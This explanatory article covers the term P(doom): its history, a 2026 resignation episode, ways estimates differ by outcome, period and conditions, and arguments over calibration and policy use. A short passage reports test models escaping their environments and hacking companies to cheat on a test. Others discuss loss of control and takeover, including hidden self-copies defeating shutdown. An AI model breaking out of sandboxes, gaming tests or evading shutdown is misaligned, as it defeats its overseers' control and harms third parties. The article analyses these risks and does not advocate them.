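# P(doom): what estimates of AI catastrophe mean, how they vary, and how proliferation raises them

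## Where the term came from and the ideas behind it

P(doom) is a person's subjective probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The notation comes from probability theory, where P(A) is the probability of an event A, and "doom" is a half-joking name for the catastrophe.

A researcher who puts her P(doom) at 20%, meaning human extinction by AI before 2100, thinks, given everything she knows, that this outcome is as likely as drawing the only black ball from a bag of five. She can therefore expect humanity to survive and still consider the danger far too great. She is not predicting that a fifth of all people will die. Her figure is a judgement rather than a measured rate, since nobody has a record of earlier civilisations that built advanced AI from which to count the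 failures. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, defines the term as a best guess and adds that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

### From a forum comment to a common question

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is in a sceptical comment that the programmer Tim Tyler posted on 25 May 2009 on LessWrong, a web forum about rational thinking whose members were already debating the dangers of AI. Tyler wrote, "I was wondering why p(doom) has apparently been so consistently overestimated." By "doom", Tyler meant the end of the world from any cause. Tyler's examples included the Doomsday Clock, on which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* shows its judgement of how close the world is to catastrophe, and the astronomer Martin Rees, who had mentioned a probability of one half in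 the book *Our Final Century*. Tyler argued that people had forecast the end for thousands of years and it had never come, and suggested that the forecasters might have wanted attention or noticed that fear sells.

Readers of LessWrong then took up the expression as shorthand, AI researchers borrowed it, and "doom" came to mean doom by AI specifically. At gatherings in the San Francisco Bay Area, such as AI researcher Katja Grace's dinner parties, a guest might open a conversation by asking for someone's P(doom) or their "timelines" (predictions of when AI would reach particular levels of ability).

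The question spread beyond these circles after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, the following March. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, began to warn publicly of catastrophe. In the spring of 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. Asking people for their P(doom) then became almost common in Silicon Valley and even outside it, according to *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025), an article in *The Atlantic*. In December 2023 Business Insider India's explainer for general readers, *What's your (p)doom?* (2023), described the expression as a way to signal one's opinion. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal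 Trade Commission, gave a figure of about 15%. The Australian rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard named its new record label p(doom) Records in 2024. Published estimates have since ranged from under 0.01% to over 99%.

### September 2026

Most of the public had no reason to know the term until 8 September 2026. That evening Jacob Coxon, aged 27, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reproduces his posts, in which he wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Coxon added that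 the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many of them spoke more mildly to the press than in private.

Coxon criticized the two companies for different faults. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake. Anthropic's staff had, he wrote, but they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would behave as responsibly, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes, as shorter accounts did not, that Coxon never called the companies' safety work fake, only too weak for the pressure on it. He also held that private companies should not decide by themselves whether to build such systems.

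Evan Hubinger replied less than an hour and a half after the first post. He leads alignment science at Anthropic, which is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and he put the probability that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Hubinger's job gave the figure weight, but it was his own estimate and, as The Next Web pointed out, neither a company forecast nor a measurement.

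Other employees followed. Samuel Marks, another research lead at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that concern rose with seniority. Outsiders cannot check this claim, and Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) concedes that the same is true of the warnings in general, while urging readers to take them seriously. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects nine such statements, which vary more than its headline suggests. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, for instance, did not know what probability to put on literal extinction, but thought humanity would need a lot of luck to avoid every bad outcome. People who reply in order to agree are a poor sample of a profession. Smith more usefully observes that surveys had shown for years that many AI researchers thought extinction was a real possibility, so Coxon had not revealed a secret.

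But the audience was much larger than for earlier warnings. By 14 September, X's counter showed 170 million views for Coxon's first post and 42 million for Hubinger's reply. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar complaint, his post drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's departure from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Lichtenberg suggests a political explanation. Since the spring, most Americans had come to oppose new data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs, so a warning against the industry reached people who already disliked it. Smith suspects that AI's recent feats had frightened people. There is little evidence for either explanation beyond timing. Lichtenberg also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's "availability cascade", in which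 a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, whatever the evidence. Cascades amplify true claims as readily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is no reason to think he was better informed than Leike or Sharma.

Part of the shock came from the number itself. AI researchers can use 10% to express great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but hardly anyone would board an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* suggests that the public heard Hubinger much as passengers would hear Boeing's head of safety announce those odds before take-off. Politicians reacted within days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, on the left, began drafting a ban on superintelligence with prison terms of up to 20 years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling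 for a coordinated slowdown, which Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed. President Trump resisted the idea.

Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports on a *Politico* poll of more than 2,000 American adults that month. About two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, including 60% of Trump voters and 70% of Kamala Harris voters. The poll also found that 17% were "almost certain" that it could, and 22% saw a very small risk or none. These answers can't be converted into values of P(doom), because "moderate" has no agreed probability and a person may be almost certain that AI *could* destroy humanity while thinking it unlikely that it will.

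Tyler's suspicion that doom is good marketing also resurfaced. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a valuation of perhaps $2 trillion, and critics accused it and OpenAI of advertising the power of their products and inviting regulation that would shut out smaller competitors. In the poll, 26% considered AI leaders' warnings a marketing stunt. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Hubinger and the others who stayed cannot say the same, though warning of extinction seems an unlikely way to attract investors. Even if the warnings are sincere, that doesn't make them correct. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026), an AI researcher outside the two companies, accepts that Coxon acted in good faith but considers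 complete extinction too improbable to be worth discussing. Lambert would rather debate AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure and biological risks.

### AGI, superintelligence and self-improvement

Coxon and Hubinger were talking mainly about AI systems more advanced than the chatbots of 2026. Coxon told CNN that the prospect of AI making itself more intelligent scared him. The systems they fear are usually described using two levels of capability.

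Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. An AGI could do an accountant's work this week and a biologist's the next without being redesigned. A superintelligent system would be far more capable than that, and in more than one field. It would outdo the best virologists at virology and also the best generals at strategy. Shortly before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that mathematicians had failed to answer for most of a century. That is a superhuman achievement in mathematics, but it doesn't show how well the same system would run a company or a war. Lambert calls such uneven ability "jagged".

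Many researchers expect that if AGI leads to superintelligence, it will do so through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the next round of research, and so on. For example, a model might write the training software for its successor, which might then write better software for the next model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said he hopes stronger AI will help make later AI safe, but in the same week he called a race towards self-improving systems risky and favoured slowing down, as Nolan reports.

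### Three ways for things to go wrong

Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that models under test had broken out of their testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Smith describes one of these incidents as a swarm of AI agents trying to cheat on a test by hacking companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. The developers had wanted the agents to show what they could do within the test and had not asked them to break into a business.

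Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. The break-outs fell short of that, since both companies could still pause some of their evaluations and add monitoring. Control would be lost if a system had hidden copies of itself on computers in a dozen countries, because switching off one machine would not stop it. The *2026 International AI Safety Report*, which Scribner cites, concludes that present systems cannot cause a loss of control over humanity, but that conclusion predates the summer's incidents. Misalignment matters so much to people with a high P(doom) because of what they expect it to become in a stronger system. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board that September, expects that superintelligence built without much better alignment would escape human control for good, and that most people could die as a result.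 The permanent loss of control over humanity's future is called disempowerment, whether or not anyone dies.

Misuse means people deliberately causing harm with AI that does what they ask. For example, a terrorist might ask a model how to make a virus more contagious and get a correct answer.

### Proliferation and racing

The harm misuse can do depends partly on how many people have a capable enough model. Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous AI capability to more actors, whether by publication, theft, copying or independent development. Suppose one company owns the model in the last example and has trained it to refuse such requests. An employee then copies the model's parameters, the numbers produced by training that determine how it behaves, and posts them online. Anyone with suitable hardware can now run the model and retrain it until it no longer refuses. A company may also publish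 the parameters on purpose, which makes the model an open-weight model. Theft and publication are hard to reverse because the owner cannot recall the copies.

Racing, in which a few actors hurry to get a capability first, is different from proliferation, though the two are often mentioned together. Coxon complained about racing, saying that each company presses on because it believes a less careful one will win if it stops. Huamani describes the same pressure between American and Chinese developers.

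Racing and proliferation can each happen without the other. Two companies might race, cut short their safety tests, and lose control of the first superintelligent system before anyone else is close to building one. Or a single cautious laboratory with no competitors might spend ten years on a dangerous system and keep it under perfect control, but cheaper computers and published research could let a hundred other groups build their own a few years later. The danger would then come from the number of owners, some of whom may be careless or malicious.

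Racing and proliferation also call for different remedies. A slowdown among the leading companies, such as Amodei proposed, would give them more time for safety work but would not prevent the theft of a model. That requires better security for the model's parameters, which would not make companies less hurried. Each problem can worsen the other, because a company in a hurry may neglect its security, and the fear that others will soon have a capability gives companies a constant reason to hurry. A newcomer that catches up with the leaders contributes to both problems, since it has joined the race and become one more owner of the capability.

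## Which outcome, period and conditions an estimate covers

Evan Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10%" specified an outcome, the death of all humans, and a period, the next ten years. Most published values of P(doom) are less specific, so comparing two people's numbers doesn't reliably show whether they expect the same future.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) specifies that he means only extinction caused by AI before he discusses any probability. Because extinction would kill everyone, he can estimate that if mathematicians lowered its probability by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation, or 0.1% of everyone alive. The same calculation wouldn't work for "doom" in general, because some of the outcomes called doom kill no one.

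### Outcomes

Extinction, the narrowest of these outcomes, means that no human remains alive. The death of most people is a wider category, and "most" may mean any share above half. The survivors might rebuild. Some people put their P(doom) at about zero because they think an advanced AI could kill nearly everyone but keep a few thousand humans for study.

In an AI takeover, AI systems govern the world without sharing human values or caring much about helping people. It might involve mass killing or no killing at all. In an interview recorded in autumn 2023 (Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*), Yoshua Bengio preferred the term "loss of control" to "existential risk" because an AI that people no longer control would not necessarily destroy them.

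Permanent disempowerment includes takeover but can also happen peacefully. Suppose governments, courts and companies hand decisions over to AI one at a time because it decides faster and better than people do. After fifty years, no one understands the systems well enough to take the decisions back.

The broadest outcome an estimate can cover is the loss of most of the future's potential value. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which on a strict reading could include a peaceful civilisation that never manages to leave the solar system. The online essay *Taboo P(doom)* describes two people with the same P(doom). One expects AI to kill humans for their atoms, while the other expects a slow disempowerment in which nobody dies and everyone may live very well, but humanity misses almost all the good the future could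 have held. A total utilitarian, who judges a future by the sum of the wellbeing in it, would consider the second outcome an immense loss because trillions of happy people never come to exist. Someone who cares mainly about people already alive might not call it a catastrophe. The two outcomes also plausibly call for different precautions.

Other outcomes don't fit these categories well. One is a long decline in population. The United States had about 26.5 million horses around 1920, when cars were taking over their work, and 6.7 million in 2023. An equal proportional fall in the human population would take the country from 340 million people to 85 million, its population in 1906. Wars fought with cheap autonomous weapons, together with falling birth rates, might cause such a decline without any superintelligence. The result would be terrible but far from extinction. Another outcome is a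 loss of purpose, in which people live in comfort but machines are better painters, generals and friends than any person.

Machines that wiped out humanity might go on to settle the galaxy with minds somewhat like ours, or they might fill it with something worthless, such as paperclips in the usual thought experiment. Both outcomes count as extinction, but they can differ in how much of the future's value is lost. Someone who thinks the humanlike minds would achieve 70% of what humanity could have achieved would call the first outcome an atrocity, but would not count it as the loss of most of the future's value.

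People can easily switch between these outcomes in the middle of an argument. A worried person who comes to doubt that AI will kill everyone may switch to disempowerment, and then to the misery of having nothing useful to do, without changing her probability estimate.

### Christiano's breakdown

Paul Christiano gave several probabilities on a podcast in the spring of 2023, and some listeners misread them. He responded by publishing separate guesses for different outcomes. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* shows these guesses as diagrams, which helps because the outcomes overlap and he did not mean readers to add their probabilities.

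Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, made up of 15% for a takeover by AI systems that humans build and 7% for a later takeover by even smarter systems that those build. He gave a 20% probability that most people die within ten years of powerful AI, meaning AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete. Takeover accounts for 11 points of the 20, and other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism, account for the other 9. His broadest estimate was a 46% probability that humanity "has somehow irreversibly messed up our future" within the same ten years. It includes the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death without takeover, and 15% for other permanent mistakes, such as creating a lasting dystopia, making unwise commitments or driving ourselves mad.

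Dividing his guesses into parts that do not overlap gives the following.

| What happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takes over and most people die | 11% |
| AI takes over and most people survive | 11% |
| Most people die without an AI takeover | 9% |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

The first two rows add up to the 22% for takeover, and the first and third add up to the 20% for mass death. Someone who wanted a single P(doom) from Christiano could defend 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%. Lists of well-known people's estimates usually give his as 50%, which is close to the 46% for his widest category and more than twice his 20% probability that most people die.

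Christiano's estimates are less precise than the table makes them look. The ten-year limit applies to the deaths but not explicitly to the takeovers, so some of the 11% in the second row could be takeovers in which most people die after the ten years. He told a reader, though, that almost all of his probability of takeover fell within that period. He also called the 9% "additional extinction probability" in one place, although he had defined it as the death of most people, and later admitted that this was imprecise. He said that his answers could be 33% one day and 66% another, and that the figures should be treated as having "0.5 significant figures".

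It can also be unclear which deaths count as caused by AI. Christiano thought it quite likely that AI would speed up change of every kind and that something else would kill people soon afterwards. He would not describe those deaths as "from AI", but his 46% can include them. If P(doom) means the probability that AI *causes* an existential catastrophe, his figure should be somewhat below 46%. How far below depends on how much of the responsibility is assigned to AI in cases such as a war fought with weapons it helped to design.

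Asking people for the probabilities of two outcomes can reveal disagreements that don't show up in a single number. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, said in 2025 that his P(doom) was about 12% and his probability of extinction by 2050 was at least 9%. Extinction by 2050 therefore makes up at least three quarters of his P(doom). In Christiano's guesses, most people die in at most 43% of the ruined futures (20 divided by 46). Christiano gives a much higher probability than Buterin that the future goes wrong, but he is much less inclined to think that people would die quickly if it did.

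### Dates and conditions

An estimate of catastrophe "ever" can be much higher than an estimate "by 2036", and never lower, because it also covers the years after 2036. People who do not expect superintelligence for fifty years should see almost no chance of it causing extinction within ten, however dangerous they think it will be.

A conditional probability is the probability of catastrophe if something else happens, usually if someone builds AGI or superintelligence. To get an unconditional probability, one multiplies it by the probability that the condition is met, then adds the probability that catastrophe happens without the condition being met. The choice between AGI and superintelligence matters because a person may think that AGI would be fairly safe and superintelligence deadly, and also that it would take decades to get from one to the other.

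Some conditions concern the methods developers use. Christiano's September 2026 warning about losing control, which Axios quoted, applied only to superintelligence built "without more robust alignment". The warning is compatible with his 2023 estimate of 22%, which sounds much less gloomy, because he may expect alignment to improve first or nobody to build superintelligence at all. He also distinguishes takeover from death, since he *expects* the loss of control but says only that most people *could* die after it.

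The condition people most often leave unstated is what governments and companies will do about the danger. Christiano's 2023 guesses took account of the efforts he expected people to make. When a reader asked about a world with no such efforts, he raised his 15% for takeover by human-built systems to about 50%, and he thought 80–90% plausible if the neglect went on indefinitely. He also doubted that such a world made sense, because companies want AI that does what customers ask and so would do some alignment work for commercial reasons alone. Anyone who asks for an estimate assuming "no policy response" should therefore specify whether that rules out only new laws or all safety work.

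*In partial defence of p(doom)*, another online essay, gives a P(doom) of about 80%. The remaining 20% rests mostly on the hope that the US government will stop everyone on the planet from creating superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, and a little on the possibility that the author is completely wrong. If, for example, 16 of those 20 points depend on the government, then the probability of doom without government action is 80 out of 84, or about 95%. An official who heard only "80%" might wrongly conclude that the author thinks policy makes little difference.

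Low figures can mislead in the same way. A person might answer 3% because she is sure that humanity would never build superintelligence without precautions. Her estimate assumes those precautions, so it would be a mistake to cite it as a reason to do without them.

### One set of beliefs, several answers

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 40% chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2036, and an 80% chance by 2100. If it is built, she thinks there is a 30% chance that AI takes over, and if AI takes over, a 50% chance that humans go extinct. To keep the sums simple, assume that takeover and extinction would both follow quickly, that only superintelligence could take over, and that the 30% is the same whenever superintelligence arrives.

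| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI take over, supposing that someone builds superintelligence? | 0.3 | 30% |
| Will AI take over by 2100? | 0.8 × 0.3 | 24% |
| Will AI take over by 2036? | 0.4 × 0.3 | 12% |
| Will AI cause human extinction by 2036? | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 | 6% |

She can truthfully tell one journalist that her P(doom) is 30% and another that it is 6%, without changing her mind in between. Two different questions can also have the same answer. Her probability of extinction by 2100 is 12% (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5), the same as her probability of takeover by 2036.

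She might instead think superintelligence is more dangerous if it comes soon, because researchers would have had less time to prepare, and so put the chance of takeover at 40% if it arrives by 2036 and 20% if it arrives later in the century. Her 80% chance of superintelligence is split evenly between the two periods, so the average is still 30% and her estimate for takeover by 2100 is still 24%. But her estimate for takeover by 2036 rises from 12% to 16%, and for extinction by then from 6% to 8%.

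The 30% can also include assumptions about policy. Suppose she thinks that, if someone builds superintelligence, there is a one in four chance that governments will have imposed strict controls first. She would put takeover at 6% with the controls and 38% without them. A quarter of 6% plus three quarters of 38% is 30%, so her headline figure is unchanged. But if an interviewer asked her to assume no major policy response, she should answer 38%.

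### Hubinger, Irving and Bengio

In October 2026, a month after Hubinger's post, Geoffrey Irving put the probability that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026). Irving is chief scientist at Resolution and previously held the same post at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. He said the figure was imprecise and reflected fundamental disputes that he did not expect anyone to settle in time.

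Irving's estimate covers the same outcome as Hubinger's but not the same period. He wrote that people's actions over the next two to ten years would decide whether that outcome happens, but he did not say when the deaths would occur. He also did not say outright in the essay whether the 50% assumes that someone builds superintelligence. He added that condition in a post on X in mid-October. The condition matters a good deal in Irving's case because he wants a pause in AI development now, and a successful pause would make it less likely that someone builds superintelligence.

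So Irving's 50% and Hubinger's "more than 10%" need not conflict. Someone who accepted Irving's figure would answer Hubinger's question with 10% if they also thought that superintelligence had a one in five chance of arriving within ten years and that any resulting deaths would come soon after. Hubinger may instead expect superintelligence sooner than that and think it less deadly than Irving does, and we can't tell which from the two numbers alone.

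Bengio's figure dates from 2023. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes him as saying, "I got around, like, 20 percent probability that it turns out catastrophic." His inputs included a 50% probability that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade and a probability of more than 50% that AI itself or people using it would turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. If the second probability assumes that AI has reached human-level abilities, the two multiply to more than 25%, so he presumably also allowed for attacks that would fall short of catastrophe.

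Bengio thus explicitly included misuse. In the autumn interview, he told Obsolete that even if researchers learned to make AI safe, someone could apply the same methods unsafely. This could be "bad actors" or a small minority of people who want AI to have its own interests and be independent of humans. He argued that danger could arise this way without "all the complicated arguments" about alignment, but he did not know whether it would lead to extinction.

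Bengio's 2023 estimate of 20% covered a wider outcome than Hubinger's "more than 10%" and included attacks by people using AI, so the higher figure doesn't show that Bengio was more worried. It is unclear whether Hubinger included such attacks. If a terrorist used a model to design a virus that killed everyone, people could reasonably disagree about whether *AI* had killed all humans. Axios uses "doom" for anything from such attacks to humans losing control of AI systems, as do many of the people who quote these figures.

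### Whether to drop the term

Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, concluded that people who want to reduce the risk should stop using the expression, mainly because it is ambiguous. He listed extinction within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, shortly after AGI and shortly after superintelligence, and reckoned there were about ten other meanings. Some people also count nuclear war and climate change as part of doom. People also disagree for different reasons depending on the meaning. A sceptic who gives a low figure for the next ten years may doubt that language models can ever become AGI, in which case arguing with her about how hard it would be to align a superintelligence is a waste of time.

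A reader of King's essay described how two people could leave such a conversation worse informed. Alice and Bob both think humanity will very probably lose control of its future to AI, and neither worries much that AI will kill everyone. Alice counts disempowerment as doom and gives 90%. Bob takes doom to mean extinction, asks why AI would kill everyone, gives 5% and adds that building AI is worth the risk. Alice concludes that Bob thinks disempowerment is unlikely, when he actually gives it 95% and thinks the technology is worth it. Neither can tell from the other's number that they agree about what will happen but disagree about whether it would be acceptable.

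King's second complaint was that the term persuades nobody. Most people find explicit probabilities odd and the idea of extinction by AI even odder, so they reject both and assume the number is made up. He pointed out that campaigners on climate change, nuclear war and asteroids left most of their probabilities in academic work and used ordinary language with the public. He recommended sentences such as "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology." His third complaint was that people worried about AI had come to use a high P(doom) to show that they belonged to the group. This gave them a reason to adopt a high number regardless of the evidence, and it gave their opponents a single group of "doomers" to mock.

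The events of September 2026 are mixed evidence on the second complaint. Jacob Coxon's post used almost the same words King had advised, and it reached far more people than Hubinger's reply. But the reply gave an explicit probability and, by Axios' account, made the warning much more explosive, so the public evidently did not ignore the number.

*In partial defence of p(doom)* concedes much of King's case, including the ambiguity and the social pressure, and agrees that the term is not particularly worth spreading. But it argues that the question is a good way to start a conversation. An AI company employee who answers "less than 1%" probably needs to hear the basic arguments, while one who answers "80%" already accepts them and can move on to discussing what people in that position should do. The essay considers the number less important than the follow-up question, "why?" For people who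 do not know the term, it suggests asking how likely it is that AGI would cause human extinction.

That version specifies the outcome, but it gives no date, and "would" leaves it unclear whether the respondent should assume that someone builds AGI. A complete version might ask for the probability that AI, whether acting on its own or in human hands, causes human extinction by 2100, given the precautions that people will actually take. King would have no objection, since his own advice for conversations with people who understand probability was to describe exactly which future events one means. The two essays therefore disagree less than their titles suggest, and the defence is right that a better question is the remedy for ambiguity. A better question does less to stop people from using their estimates as a badge, since they can still compete over a well-defined 80%.

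Sorting people by an undefined P(doom) is risky, even into broad groups such as "under 1%", "about 20%" and "over 90%". Bob's 5% would place him among the mild optimists, though he thinks humanity will almost certainly lose control of its future.

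## What a probability of an unprecedented event means and what it can guide

Suppose Alice and Bob agree to estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and Bob again answers 5%. His number is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. *The Dutch Book Arguments*, a book about the rules credences should obey, gives the example of someone who is 20% confident that she switched off the gas before leaving home. The 20% describes her state of mind, since the gas is either on or off. Whether she should turn back depends on both her credence and how much harm a fire would do.

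### Coherence and bets

A person's credences should at least be consistent with each other. Nobody should be more confident that sea levels will rise by over two metres in the next hundred years than that they will rise by over one, because any rise of over two metres is also a rise of over one. The probabilities a person gives to a claim and its denial should also add up to 100%.

Philosophers often defend these rules with an argument about bets. On the betting interpretation, your credence in a claim is the fraction of a dollar you would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true. *Dutch Book Arguments*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a person with a credence of 0.51 in a claim and 0.51 in its denial. She would pay $1.02 for the two tickets, and exactly one will pay out, so she loses two cents whatever happens. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees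 a loss a Dutch book. The argument assumes, as the entry points out, that people's credences match the odds at which they would bet, but people's credences about extinction don't match those odds.

A ticket that pays $1 if AI has killed everyone by 2036 is worthless even to someone certain of doom, because nobody would be alive to collect. An optimist and a pessimist can instead bet through a loan, in which the optimist gives the pessimist $100 now and the pessimist repays a larger sum in 2036 if humanity survives. Ignoring interest, a pessimist who puts the chance of extinction by then at 10% would break even by repaying $111, since 90% of $111 is about $100. But an ordinary loan at 5% interest would grow to $163 over those ten years, so the terms she accepts would mostly reflect how badly she wants money now.

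Coherence also permits almost any estimate. Evan Hubinger could assign 10% to extinction and 90% to survival, and a sceptic could assign 0.01% and 99.99%, without either of them giving a bookmaker a sure profit.

### Calibration and scoring rules

Checking whether someone's credences match the world requires many of them. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 100 of the 1,000 days for which she gave a 10% chance of rain, on about 300 of the 1,000 for which she gave 30%, and so on.

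Scoring rules turn such a record into a number. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting an event as 1 and its absence as 0, so lower is better. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 10% chance. If she reports 10%, her expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1², or 0.09. If she reports 50%, it is 0.25, and if she reports 1%, it is about 0.098. Reporting her true belief gives the lowest expected penalty, which is why statisticians call the rule "proper". The logarithmic score, which is also proper, is the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, so a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then occurs gets an infinite penalty.

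A single event can't establish whether a forecaster is well calibrated. If humanity is still here in 2036, that won't refute Hubinger's estimate, because he gave survival a probability of up to 90%. It will also be only weak evidence for the sceptic who said 0.01%. Survival is only 1.11 times as likely on the sceptic's estimate as on an estimate of exactly 10% (0.9999 divided by 0.9), so someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right should move to about 53% for the sceptic and 47% for Hubinger. If humanity does not survive, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) cites a warning that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus can safely predict survival, because their points won't matter if everybody dies.

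For other one-off events, a forecaster can use the record of similar cases. An insurer estimates your chance of crashing next year from the records of thousands of drivers your age in your city. These drivers are its reference class, the set of past cases from which it takes a rate. For AI-caused extinction, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, past economic transformations such as the industrial revolution, and accidents that caused mass deaths. Each class gives a different rate, and there is no agreed way to choose between them. An excellent record on elections therefore doesn't demonstrate a forecaster's skill at this question, though it may show that she is careful with numbers in general.

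### Hinton's two figures

Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the existential threat from AI depends on whether he takes other people's opinions into account. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes him as saying in 2024 that he actually thought the risk was "more than 50 percent." He added that he did not usually say so because other people thought it was lower, and that a plausible figure taking account of the opinions of everybody he knew was 10 to 20%.

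Hinton's 50% is his own reading of the arguments. His 10–20% includes deference to informed people who have looked at the same arguments and been less alarmed, since he knows he might be the one who is mistaken. He can consistently hold both figures if he uses them for different purposes. When deciding whether to support a ban, he should use the 10–20%, because it reflects everything he knows, including what his colleagues think. Researchers who want to pool many people's judgements in a survey should ask him for the 50%, because the survey will do the averaging.

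Suppose three researchers privately put the probability of AI catastrophe at 60%, 10% and 5%, an average of 25%. If each moves halfway to the average before answering, they report 42.5%, 17.5% and 15%. The average is still 25%, but the gap between the highest and lowest has halved, so they seem to disagree much less than they do. If one person defers and the others don't, the average changes too. Hinton's choice of figure therefore affects any list that includes him, such as Growiec and Prettner's, which has him at 50%.

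He doesn't put much weight on either number. Fortune quotes him as saying the probability of a takeover is very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%. More recently, he told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" but that nobody really knew how to give a sensible estimate.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using the numbers in policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, accept that people can attach probabilities to unique events, but they object to governments acting on such probabilities. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) starts from the liberal democratic principle that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A probability stated without evidence gives people no reason to accept a restriction.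 If Narayanan and Kapoor announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, everyone would ask for the evidence.

It is a good principle, but it can also count against AI companies. A company that builds a dangerous system exposes people to a danger they never agreed to, and those people could also demand a justification that reasonable people can't reject. So the principle alone doesn't determine who has to supply the evidence.

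Narayanan and Kapoor next assume that a forecaster can justify a probability only from past cases, a theory or her own judgement. They reject past cases because there is no reference class, or set of similar events, for extinction by AI. They concede that this is a matter of degree, since even the collapse of the USSR had no perfect precedent, but they think extinction by AI is much further from anything on record. They argue that the proposed classes provide no evidence about whether people will develop superintelligence or lose control of it. They seem right about extinction itself, but less so about some of the events that could lead to it. People can count software thefts, failed safety tests and cases of AI systems evading their operators, though the counts don't show how often such failures end in extinction.

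Astronomers can use theory to estimate the chance of an asteroid collision larger than any on record. They have observed thousands of small impacts, and physics relates the size of an impact to its frequency and to the dust it would throw up. Researchers have no comparable theory for AI. Some have estimated the computing power an AGI would need from comparisons with the human brain, but such an estimate wouldn't show whether people could control the AGI.

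This leaves judgement, and a forecaster might ask others to trust hers because of her record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that no one can tell from a record whether she exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, and the second does too, except that she never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be confident that the first forecaster would get the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the Brier score. It takes so many because the two differ on only one forecast in a hundred, and then by very little.

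The calculation uses total scores, but a more direct check would be faster. One could collect 2,000 events to which the second forecaster gave 1%. If she were calibrated, about 20 would happen, but the actual number would be about ten, because the true probabilities average 0.5%. That shortfall would raise serious doubts about her forecasts. The conclusion still holds for AI, though, because nobody has 2,000 events that resemble extinction, and her average record on other kinds of rare events would not show how well she forecasts it.

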